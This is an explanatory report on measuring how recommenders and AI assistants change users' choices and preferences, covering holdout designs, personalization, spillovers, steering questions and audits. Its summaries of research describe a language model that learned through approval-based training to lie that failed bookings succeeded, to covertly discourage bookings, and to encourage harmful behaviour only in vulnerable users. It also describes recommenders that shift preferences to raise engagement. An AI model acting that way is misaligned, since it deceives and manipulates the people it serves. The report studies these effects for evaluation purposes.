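Both groups see the new version on the same day, so the season and other updates affect them equally. They differ only in what they saw on earlier days. The design is called "cookie-cookie-day" because Google identified users by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Google kept the same cookies in the first group and drew new ones for the second group each day.

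The team applied the design to 10 changes in the number and ranking of ads. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and curves with the same learning rate fitted all 10 changes reasonably well. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on. Good ads made people more likely to click on later ones, and poor ads taught them to ignore ads. As a result, Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, although short experiments might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

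Some people asked Hohnhold and colleagues whether these effects were an artifact of studying only long-lived cookies, since anyone who deletes their cookies drops out of the long-term group. The team replied that such a bias would be unlikely to follow ad quality so consistently. An assistant with user accounts would have less of this problem.

Extrapolating from a short test is harder. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day experiment and tried to estimate how fast users changed. The true rate was 0.33 per day. Their method gave an average estimate of 0.34, with a standard error of 0.05. The cookie-cookie-day design gave 0.58, with a standard error of 2.1, because it had to split users into 14 groups instead of two.

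### Three parts of a long-run effect

When the assistant learns too, one-day users are no longer a fair comparison, because the assistant has months of data on how long-term users respond to suggestions and none on people getting their first suggestion today. Evan Munro and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that the cookie-cookie-day design is biased when a system personalizes what it shows. They divide the long-run effect into a direct effect, a user learning effect and a personalization effect.

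A hypothetical assistant remembers what its users tell it and which suggestions they follow. After six months, the developer records how many users in each of four randomly chosen groups book a dinner out on a Friday.

| Suggestions over the past six months | Suggestion on Friday | Memory the assistant uses on Friday | Book a dinner out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Built without suggestions | 40% |
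| No | Yes | Built without suggestions | 48% |
| Yes | Yes | Built without suggestions | 51% |
| Yes | Yes | Built with suggestions | 60% |

Let B(s, u, m) be the booking rate. Here s is 1 if users get a suggestion on Friday, u is 1 if they have lived with suggestions for six months, and m is 1 if the assistant's memory comes from six months of suggesting things to them. Otherwise each is 0. The total effect is B(1, 1, 1) − B(0, 0, 0) = 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points, and it has three parts:

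- The direct effect is B(1, 0, 0) − B(0, 0, 0) = 48 − 40 = 8 points. This is what a suggestion does for people who aren't used to getting any, from an assistant that has never seen them react to one.
- The user learning effect is B(1, 1, 0) − B(1, 0, 0) = 51 − 48 = 3 points. The assistant's information is the same in both groups, so the difference comes from the users.
- The personalization effect is B(1, 1, 1) − B(1, 1, 0) = 60 − 51 = 9 points. The users have had the same experience, but the assistant has different information about them.

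The cookie-cookie-day design would compare the 60% in the last row with the 48% in the second. This would give 12 points of user learning instead of the correct 3, because it would include the 9 points due to personalization. Sadeghi and colleagues' calculation also gives 12 points here, for the same reason.

The group in the third row is the difficult one to create. An assistant does not normally treat a long-term user as if it had never made them a suggestion, so the developer has to interfere with the assistant's memory.

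### Freezing the memory or borrowing another

One remedy is to freeze personalization as it was before the experiment:

1. The developer saves a copy of what the assistant knows about each user before the first suggestion.
2. For six months, one group gets suggestions and another doesn't.
3. On the day of the measurement, both groups get a suggestion based on their saved copies.
4. The difference between their booking rates is the user learning effect.

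The saved copies are equally old in both groups, so they don't favor either one, but they may be badly out of date. If Maria has moved across town since January, her response to a suggestion near her old apartment won't show much about how she responds to good suggestions.

The other remedy gives long-term users the personalization of similar people who got no suggestions. The developer matches each long-term user to someone in the holdout with similar traits and bookings before the experiment, then has the assistant use the match's current profile. That profile is up to date and contains no reactions to suggestions. But if the borrowed profiles fit people less well than their own would, suggestions will work worse in the long-term group, and the user learning effect will look too small. In simulations by Munro and colleagues, designs that intervene in personalization recovered the separate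 effects.

Freezing a conversational assistant would involve more than switching off its list of saved facts. The assistant may also search old conversations, read a calendar that contains past bookings, or use a ranking model that the developer keeps retraining on the user's choices, and each would have to go back to its earlier state. The assistant would still need the current conversation to answer follow-up questions, and a user can restore a memory there just by writing, "You know I loved that noodle place."

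Some information should never be frozen, such as a nut allergy that a user mentioned in March. Borrowing another person's profile raises a similar problem, and it also threatens privacy, because a suggestion could reveal something about that person. A developer could borrow only a coarse summary, such as preferred cuisines and prices, and keep each user's own allergies and address. It would also be sensible to do this on only a few randomly chosen occasions, because a user whose assistant seems to forget everything for a month may stop trusting it, and the test itself would then have changed the user.

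An old memory can also hide a real change in taste. If six months of suggestions have given Maria a liking for hand-pulled noodles, an assistant with her January profile will keep offering her pasta. She may accept fewer of its suggestions than before, so the user learning effect could be zero or negative even though her preferences have shifted. When the assistant gets her current profile back, it suggests noodles and she books. The calculation counts that booking under personalization, although it depends on both her new taste and the assistant's knowledge of it. To help detect this, the developer could add a fifth group, in which people from the holdout are given the profiles of similar long-term users, and see whether they accept noodle suggestions as often.

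User learning also includes changes other than a shift in preferences. The 3 points could come from greater trust in the assistant, more skill at asking it questions or a habit of booking on Fridays. To look for a change in preferences, the developer still has to switch suggestions off for both groups and compare their later choices. Giving both groups the ordinary assistant again would not work, because it would still have more data on one group's reactions.

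### Predicting a shift before it happens

All these experiments detect a preference shift only after exposing people to whatever caused it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a company to predict the shift from its existing logs before it releases a new recommender:

1. The company trains a model on what past users saw and chose. After each choice, the model estimates the user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice.
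2. It then runs a simulation in which the new recommender offers a list, a simulated user picks from it, and the model updates that user's preferences. Repeating this many times produces a predicted path of preferences.
3. It runs the same simulation with a recommender that offers items at random. The researchers call the resulting path "natural", as an approximation to having no recommender.
4. It measures how far apart the two paths are.

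The measure adds up a difference over all the simulated choices:

distance = sum over t of E[value of xₜ under uₜ − value of xₜ under nₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t with the new recommender, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, nₜ is the preferences they would have had on the natural path, and E is the average over simulations. If Maria picks the trattoria and values it at 8, but would have valued it at 5 after random suggestions, that choice adds 3 to the distance. A new dislike for something she never picks adds nothing. If she picks a place she would have valued more on the natural path, the difference is negative and can cancel out a shift elsewhere.

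Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They programmed these users to drift towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. They also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving others towards those tastes. The table gives totals over a simulated history, with the distances calculated from the published averages.

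| What the recommender's training rewarded | Value under current preferences | Value under natural preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| All future choices | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| All future choices, plus fit with initial and natural preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences so that they enjoyed items they would have slightly disliked if their preferences had developed naturally. Adding the two extra terms to its training removed most of the shift but also reduced engagement by about 30%.

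These figures rely on the users' true preferences, which a real company would not know. When the researchers estimated preferences from the simulated logs, the distance was about 3.5 instead of 8.6 for the second recommender, and 1.5 instead of 0.7 for the third. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but they missed more than half of the larger shift.

Estimating preferences also requires a rule for how people choose, given what they want. Carroll and colleagues assume they know this rule. In their simulation, the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its value and in proportion to how common it is in the list. Suppose a real assistant starts putting the trattoria first, and Maria books it because she rarely reads past the first option. Under a rule that ignores position, her booking would look like a new taste for the trattoria.

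The researchers found that their estimates remained fairly accurate with one incorrect rule, and that incorrect rules predicted choices less accurately, which would give a company some warning. But two rules can predict choices equally well and imply different reasons for them. Users who come to trust the assistant will pick its first suggestion more often, and so will users who come to like what it suggests. More logs of the same kind would not distinguish these two explanations, but randomizing the order of the list would help.

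Choosing the natural path is a value judgment as much as a technical assumption. People without an assistant get their ideas from friends and reviews, not at random. The path also depends on the catalog, because if half the listed restaurants are pizzerias, random suggestions will introduce people to a lot of pizza. There is also no general reason to prefer the tastes someone would have developed anyway. The measure would even penalize an assistant for giving a user a taste he wanted to have. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalize some harmless changes, and present it as a cautious way to flag shifts that deserve a closer look.

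### Why training can reward changing the user

The recommender that planned ahead shifted people's preferences because that raised its score, though nobody had instructed it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when this happens, with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one a system shows him at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is zero over two steps and positive over three or more, so a system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

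They prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the best average rating a system can get is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, whether or not the person would have wanted it.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people distrust the site later, so a system that considers only the next click will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Maximizing what the person wanted at the start doesn't help either. If Bob had already believed conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him, and would persuade him again if he began to doubt them.

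Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI system that can change a person's preferences, including satisfying the person's initial preferences, their final ones, or the ones they would have developed without the system. Each goal either rewards some influence that people might not want or forbids so much that the system often does nothing. For instance, one goal permits only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no system. If Bob would want to see conspiracy theories as a believer but not as a skeptic, the system could not show him any. It also could not help someone eat less meat if their present and future selves disagreed about whether they should.

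Assistants learn from approval as well as engagement. In a common method of training language models, people compare replies and the developer rewards the model for writing the kind those people prefer. They judge each reply after it has already affected them, so a reply can be rated highly because it influenced them as well as because it was useful.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests how training on users' approval changes a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the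 problem. After training, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. A user who decides against a trip after such a conversation has changed their mind because of the assistant, and may leave satisfied.

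In another set, the model acted as a therapist. Only 2% of users responded well when it encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect this difference in treatment. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant's memory could supply the same kind of information about real people.

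The simulated users had weaknesses from the start, so the experiment is evidence that training can exploit existing weaknesses, but not that it changes people's preferences. The researchers also decided how the users would rate each reply, and they acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human judgements taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

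In the therapy result, the model treated the vulnerable 2% differently based on information about them, so an experiment that swapped that information would count the harm as a personalization effect. In the dinner example, the 9 points due to personalization could mean that the assistant found restaurants that suited people better, or that it learned which arguments each person finds hard to resist. Distinguishing these requires checking what the assistant wrote and whether people were glad they went.

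Averages can also hide an effect on so few people. If suggestions raised bookings by 50 percentage points among 2% of users and had no effect on the rest, the overall rate would rise by only one point, which a small experiment would miss. The developer would need far fewer users if it knew which ones to examine, but in the therapy experiment the model learned to identify them during training without being instructed to.

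## What can a holdout miss?

A holdout measures only differences between the two groups. If an assistant has influenced both groups equally, that influence cancels out when their results are compared. The trattoria test could correctly measure an effect of 15 percentage points and still miss much of the assistant's influence.

### Influence that came before the test

In 2023, the social network X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed surveys before and after.

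Before the experiment, 76% of these people used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore turned the algorithm on for some people who hadn't been using it and off for some who had.

| | Off throughout | Switched on | On throughout | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
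| Expressed negative views of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

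Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27% of posts, compared with 22%) and far fewer from news outlets (11%, compared with 27%). People who had the algorithm switched on began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would then have contained a larger share of posts from conservative accounts, 9 percentage points more than the feeds of people who had never switched, though only a small part of the sample provided this data. People who had the algorithm switched off kept the accounts they already followed, so they still saw those accounts' posts.

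This explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off, so persistence is inferred by comparing two different groups of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality.

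The result may explain why an earlier, larger experiment detected no change in users' political attitudes. During the 2020 election, Guess and his coauthors replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The sample included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). These users had already been using the algorithmic feeds, so the experiment could not show how the feeds had affected them before it began.

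The same thing could happen with an assistant that has been suggesting the trattoria for a year. In this hypothetical case, the developer can compare three groups:

| Group | Book the trattoria |
|---|---|
| New users who have never had suggestions | 20% |
| Long-standing users, with suggestions withdrawn | 45% |
| Long-standing users who still get suggestions | 60% |

A holdout of long-standing users shows an effect of 15 points. If the new users are otherwise similar, the full effect is 40 points, because another 25 points persist after the suggestions stop. If going to the trattoria had become a firm habit, both groups of long-standing users might book at a rate of 60%, and the holdout would show no effect.

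The remedy is to assign some new users to a holdout on the day they sign up and keep them there. This is slow. An assistant that gains 10,000 users a month would need about eight months to enroll the 78,000 people required to detect a one-point effect, and habits would then need more time to form. New users may also differ from the people who signed up years ago, and many will have used another assistant that made similar suggestions. The developer could at least report results for new and long-standing users separately, since finding no effect among long-standing users could mean either that the suggestions never changed their preferences or that they did so before the holdout began and the change lasted.

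### A model that learns from both groups

Even when people in the holdout get no suggestions, they may use a search page or a ranking model that the developer trains on everybody's behavior. Suppose the suggestions lead many people to book the trattoria. If the model ranks popular restaurants higher, those bookings move the trattoria up the search results, where people in the holdout see it too. If bookings in the holdout rise from 45% to 50% as a result, the measured effect falls from 15 points to 10.

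The holdout also affects the model, because in an evenly split test, half of the model's training data comes from people choosing without suggestions. If the developer later gives everyone suggestions, the model no longer gets this data and may start to behave differently than it did in the test.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied what happens when a recommender learns from choices it has already influenced, which they call algorithmic confounding. They simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed and who were more likely to pick items near the top of their list. Some recommenders learned from these choices once, while others retrained after every round.

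To measure the effect, the researchers compared the items chosen by pairs of similar users. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. With one round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the level that ideal recommendations would produce, then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap kept rising past that level, but users were no better off. The users whose choices became most alike generally got the least value from what they chose.

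Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing a new recommender on such data favors designs similar to the old one. They advise companies to log which recommendations were live alongside what users did, so that analysts can later try to separate the two.

A comparison between two recommenders can also be biased when both learn from the same pool of data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this symbiosis bias. One recommender may suggest unfamiliar restaurants to its users and learn which ones they like. The other can then suggest those restaurants without having shown its own users the ones people disliked. The second recommender therefore looks better in the test than it would if it served every user alone.

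In the most severe simulated cases, this could make the rate at which users took up a recommender's items look almost ten times as high as it was. Some comparisons had little bias.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a real test where a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. In the comparison countries, people watched or read more new content if their tastes overlapped with those of people in the countries with the promotion, probably because the shared model had learned which new items were good. They caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

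They compare three remedies:

- The developer can train a separate model on each group's data. Each model then has less to learn from. With a 5% holdout, one model would get 19 times as much data as the other, and the difference in quality would bias the comparison. Using two small groups of equal size, and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, avoids that imbalance.
- The developer can randomize clusters of users with similar tastes, such as countries, so that less of what the model learns in one group applies to the other. This makes the estimate less precise, and clusters never separate perfectly.
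- The developer can divide the items as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own half of the restaurants. Both versions of the system then have fewer good options to offer.

All three reduced the bias in the main simulations, where dividing both users and items worked best and clustering worked least well. But clustering didn't introduce a new bias by depriving the models of data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that fully isolating the groups is often infeasible.

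A conversational assistant's language model can't carry information between the groups if it stays fixed during the test. But the assistant may also rely on a restaurant ranking that updates every night, and the developer would need to freeze that ranking or keep a separate one for each group.

### Suggestions that reach the holdout anyway

People in the holdout can also learn about the trattoria from a friend who got the suggestion, from the same company's map app, or from a rival assistant. Suppose these routes are as persuasive as the suggestion itself. If they reach 40% of the holdout, that 40% books at the rate of 60% and the rest at 45%:

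0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%

The measured effect is 60 − 51 = 9 points instead of 15. In general, the measured effect equals the true effect times the share of the holdout that the suggestion doesn't reach by another route.

| Share of the holdout reached another way | Holdout users who book | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 15 points |
| 20% | 48% | 12 points |
| 40% | 51% | 9 points |
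| 80% | 57% | 3 points |

People can turn to substitutes when a system changes. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, people who lost the algorithmic feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Those apps also use recommendation algorithms, so people partly replaced one algorithm with others.

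Whether a spillover is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. A friend can pass on the assistant's suggestion only because the assistant gave it to someone, so the right comparison for measuring everything the assistant causes is the 45% who would book if nobody had received the suggestion. A rival assistant would still make the suggestion if this one stopped. If rivals account for the whole 40%, 9 points correctly measures what this assistant adds.

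Spillovers can also make an effect look too large. If the trattoria has 40 tables and the suggestion fills 30 of them, some people in the holdout will try to book and find the place full. Their lost bookings widen the gap between the groups without adding any customers.

A developer can withhold the trattoria from holdout users in all of its own apps, so that they don't see it suggested in another one. To deal with tips between friends, it can randomize whole groups of friends or whole cities, but ten cities provide much less information than ten thousand independent users. It has little control over what rival assistants suggest. It could ask people in the holdout where they heard of the trattoria, or recruit a panel that agrees to share its browsing, and use the data to estimate how much these other sources have shrunk the measured effect.

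### Questions that steer

An assistant can influence a choice before it suggests anything. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes asking an assistant for a restaurant and being asked to choose between meat and fish, and between elegant and informal. If the developer withholds only the final suggestion from the holdout group, people in both groups will have answered those questions, so comparing the groups won't reveal any effect the questions had.

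Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model this mathematically, without data from users. In their model, an assistant repeatedly divides the options into groups, and the user picks the group that seems best on average. Suppose Maria would value dinner at 8 at the noodle bar, 6 at the trattoria and 1 at a bistro, but doesn't yet know any of the places. If the assistant asks, "The trattoria, or something else?", she compares 6 with an average of 4.5 and picks the trattoria. If it offers the noodle bar first, she compares 8 with an average of 3.5 and picks the noodle bar. Where she eats depends on the order of the offers, although each answer she gives is reasonable.

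Steering has a limit in this model. Maria never ends up with an option worth less to her than 5, the average value of the three options, so no sequence of questions could get her to the bistro. Real users can also ask for more details or change their minds, which the model doesn't allow.

The assistant that asks the questions can be separate from the system that picks the product. Li (2026) tested this arrangement in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using only simulated users. In each case, one product was better on one feature and its rival was better on another. A language model asked the simulated user one question about which of two features mattered more. Another model then recommended a product without knowing which one had a sponsor.

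| Instruction to the model asking the question | Sponsored product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question | 40% |
| Be helpful, but the platform benefits from one product | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The one-sided question left the simulated user worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. An AI judge examined 20 of these conversations and correctly found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, so checking only the final recommendation would miss the question's influence. Li stresses that the harmful instruction was deliberate and that the experiment does not measure how often real platforms ask such questions.

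In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Everyone then read a prepared answer. Two in three answers broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

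| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a correct answer | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also accepted more of the answers they received, which was probably partly justified, since those answers fitted the preferences they had just stated. But they spent less time reading and accepted more answers that broke their requirements. They accepted 60% of flawed answers when a question had covered the flawed part of the decision, and 43% when none had. The decisions were hypothetical, so people spending their own money might check more carefully.

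Besides lowering people's guard, asking about a preference may create it, as in the experiments on constructed preferences. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that it is unrealistic for assistants to assume users already have well-formed preferences.

People also don't always follow an assistant's steering. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of real conversations, classified users as going along with the steering in about 30% of conversations, going against it in another 30%, and neutral in the rest. Like acceptance rates, these figures don't show how often the assistant caused the user's next step. The study also warns that updates to the system can change how much it steers without users noticing.

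How an assistant chooses and describes options can have similar effects. ProMarket reports that conversational recommenders moved people towards higher spending in this way without their noticing. If an assistant lists three restaurants and the developer removes one for the holdout, the test measures the effect of listing that restaurant, but not the effect of the assistant having chosen the other two.

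To include these influences, the developer has to randomize earlier in the conversation. Suppose 36% of users book the trattoria after a neutral question and no suggestion, 45% after the assistant's usual question and no suggestion, and 60% after the usual question and the suggestion. If the developer withholds only the suggestion, the measured effect is 15 percentage points. If the developer also replaces the usual question with the neutral one, the measured effect is 24 points, nine of which come from the usual question.

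### People who leave and effects that come late

The longer a test runs, the more people drop out, and the two groups may lose different kinds of people. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds, a method that calculates how far selective dropout could have moved an estimate, and concluded that dropout could not explain their results.

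Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 users to get suggestions and 1,000 to the holdout. After six months, 900 remain in the group with suggestions and 800 in the holdout, because some people in the holdout found the assistant less useful without suggestions and left.

1. Of the 900 who remain with suggestions, 540 book the trattoria (60%). Of the 800 who remain in the holdout, 360 do (45%).
2. If suggestions never drive anyone away, about 100 of the 900 stayed only because of the suggestions. They have no counterparts in the holdout, so the developer should remove them, but it doesn't know who they are.
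3. If all 100 booked, removing them leaves 440 bookings among 800 people, or 55%. If none did, it leaves 540 among 800, or 67.5%.
4. The effect on people who would have stayed either way is therefore between 10 and 22.5 points.

The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by counting bookings from the restaurant's own list, which includes people who have stopped using the assistant.

A short test can miss effects that take longer to appear, and it can also pick up novelty effects that later fade. The seven-week experiment on X found changes in opinions about current events but not in party loyalty. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. A developer could keep a small holdout for a year or more, but spillovers would have more time to reach it. The company would also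 probably change the assistant during that time, so the result would be an average over several versions.

### Withholding help and testing persuasion

A holdout deprives some people of suggestions that may be useful. Missing a restaurant tip does little harm, but missing a suggestion to see a doctor about chest pain could kill someone, and no estimate of uplift would justify withholding it. In less extreme cases, whether a holdout is justified depends on how confident the developer is that the suggestion helps. If the developer doesn't know whether it does good or harm, giving it to everyone is also a risk, and doesn't help anyone find out. A sensible policy would exclude urgent advice from the test, answer direct requests for help, and end the test early if people in the holdout are clearly suffering.

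Consent is harder to handle because asking for it changes who takes part. The X researchers obtained consent from every participant and used only feed settings that any user could already choose. About 9,800 candidates remained after the screening for active users. Of these, 8,363 agreed to take part, 6,043 completed the first survey and 4,965 completed the second, so the results describe about half of the people who could have joined. People may also behave differently if they know what a test is about. Zheng and colleagues did not tell participants about the planted errors until afterwards, because a warning would have made them look for errors.

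A company could ask users for general permission to run tests, let them opt out, and tell them later what it tested. Whether that is enough should depend on what the test does to people. An ordinary holdout exposes nobody to more persuasion than before. In Salvi and colleagues' bookselling experiment, the researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade people, but they used paid volunteers and told them about it afterwards. A company that ran the same experiment on its customers without asking would expose them to extra persuasion to find out how well it works.

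## How would an audit of a deployed assistant be run, and who could run it?

Suppose a company says its shopping assistant only helps people find things they already want. When users mention they are training for a race, the assistant often suggests a particular running watch, even if they haven't asked about watches. An independent auditor wants to know whether this suggestion predicts purchases or causes them.

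### An audit in eight steps

1. Fix the claim. Before seeing any data, the auditor writes down a claim that could prove false, such as "the suggestion causes fewer than half of the purchases that follow it". A share caused below half would favor predicting, and a share above half would favor causing.
2. Choose the baseline condition. The users didn't ask for this suggestion, so the assistant can stay silent in the holdout. For users who do ask for a watch, the baseline could be a neutral list in random order. If the watch sells as well from the list, singling it out made no difference, which favors predicting (although appearing on the list may have caused some purchases). If it sells better when the assistant singles it out, that favors causing.
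3. Record organic tendencies. The auditor notes which watches each user has already looked at. Browsing records are safer than a survey, because asking people about a watch can influence them. If most users had been looking at the suggested watch, that favors predicting. If few had, the suggestion is more likely to have caused any purchases that follow.
4. Randomize. A random half of the users get the suggestion, and the auditor uses shops' sales records to count how many people in each half buy the watch within 30 days. Equal rates favor predicting, and a higher rate after the suggestion favors causing.
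5. Estimate uplift by group. The auditor repeats the comparison separately for users who had and hadn't looked at the watch. An uplift that is small compared with a group's organic purchase rate favors predicting, and a relatively large one favors causing.
6. Bound the share caused. An upper limit below half favors predicting, and a lower limit above half favors causing. Any other result leaves the claim undecided.
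7. Retest without the assistant. Three months later, everyone picks a voucher for one of several sports brands from the same list. If both halves pick the watch's maker equally often, there is no sign that the suggestion caused a preference shift. If the half that got the suggestion picks it more often, the suggestion probably had a lasting effect, though some of those people may simply like the watch they bought.
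8. Report. The auditor publishes the baseline, the margins of error, the number of dropouts and the results for every group, since the assistant may mostly predict for some users and mostly cause for others.

Suppose 40,000 users take part, with these results:

| Users | Buy the watch without the suggestion | Buy it with the suggestion | Uplift | Lower limit on share caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
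| Had looked at the watch (20%) | 16% | 18% | 2 points | 11% |
| Had not looked at it (80%) | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 67% |
| All users | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 33% |

The uplift is the same in both groups, but the suggestion caused at least two-thirds of the purchases among people who had never looked at the watch. Allowing for sampling error, that minimum share is between 60% and 72%, compared with between 2% and 19% among people who had looked at it.

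The upper limit is 100% in every row. So few people buy the watch that, in principle, all the buyers who saw the suggestion could be persuadables, and all the people who would have bought it unprompted could be sleeping dogs. For a rare purchase, an experiment alone can show that a suggestion caused most of the sales that followed it, but not that it caused few of them. The company's claim needs an extra assumption. If at most 0.5% of users are sleeping dogs, the suggestion caused at most (2 + 0.5) ÷ 6, or 42%, of the sales that followed it, and the claim is true for users as a whole, though still false for those who had never looked at the watch.

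### Auditing only the answers

Outsiders can at least question an assistant and record its answers without the company's help. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, did this with 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots. They put each question three times to ChatGPT, to Google's Gemini and to Google Search, which sometimes answers with an AI-written summary called an AI Overview.

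ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers where it recommended a product or brand, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, only about 18% of the products in the two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products.

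These habits could affect what people buy, but the audit used automated browsers to ask the questions and nobody acted on the answers, so we can't tell whether "my pick" changes many purchases or none. An audit of this kind can find patterns worth testing, such as an assistant favoring brands that pay its developer, but it can't show an effect on users.

Auditors also have to collect answers from the product that people use. Many researchers query models through an API, a channel for software developers, because it gives them more control. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to ChatGPT's website and to its API moments apart, on average only 12% of the websites cited in the two answers appeared in both. An experimental chatbot built on the API may therefore influence people differently from the public product.

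### Changing what people see from outside

Outsiders can run a randomized experiment if volunteers install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used one to study search engines. For five months from September 2023, 85 volunteers searched as usual while the extension made random changes to the results, such as swapping the top two. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from an initial test gave no sign that people noticed them. The analysis covers about 45,600 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

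People clicked on Google's top result 43% of the time when it stayed in first place, 24% when the extension moved it to second, and about 16% when it moved to third. If fixed preferences alone determined clicks, all three figures would be the same. Being first rather than second therefore caused at least 44% of the clicks that the top result got in first place. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this figure, 1 − 24 ÷ 43, "algorithmic distortion".

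Google's ranking both predicted and influenced what people wanted. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, but the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in that position than other results did when moved there.

The researchers use these figures to estimate performative power, a measure of how far a platform can change what its users do:

performative power = the largest value, over all alternatives a, of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

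Here q is a single search, and a is another way the platform could arrange the page. The value z₀ is 1 if the person clicks on a given result under the current arrangement and 0 if not, and zₐ is the same for the alternative arrangement. In the trattoria example, if the only alternative is to suggest nothing, performative power is the share of users whose decision the suggestion changes. The average effect of 15 points is a lower limit on that share.

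Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had in mind the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. The company had moved rival services down the page and put boxes with its own products in prominent positions. In the experiment, when Google showed shopping boxes, the combination of boxes, ads and a one-place demotion cut clicks on the top result by 66%. To illustrate the possible effect on a rival, the researchers imagine a site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. If demotion cuts those clicks by 53% on average, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

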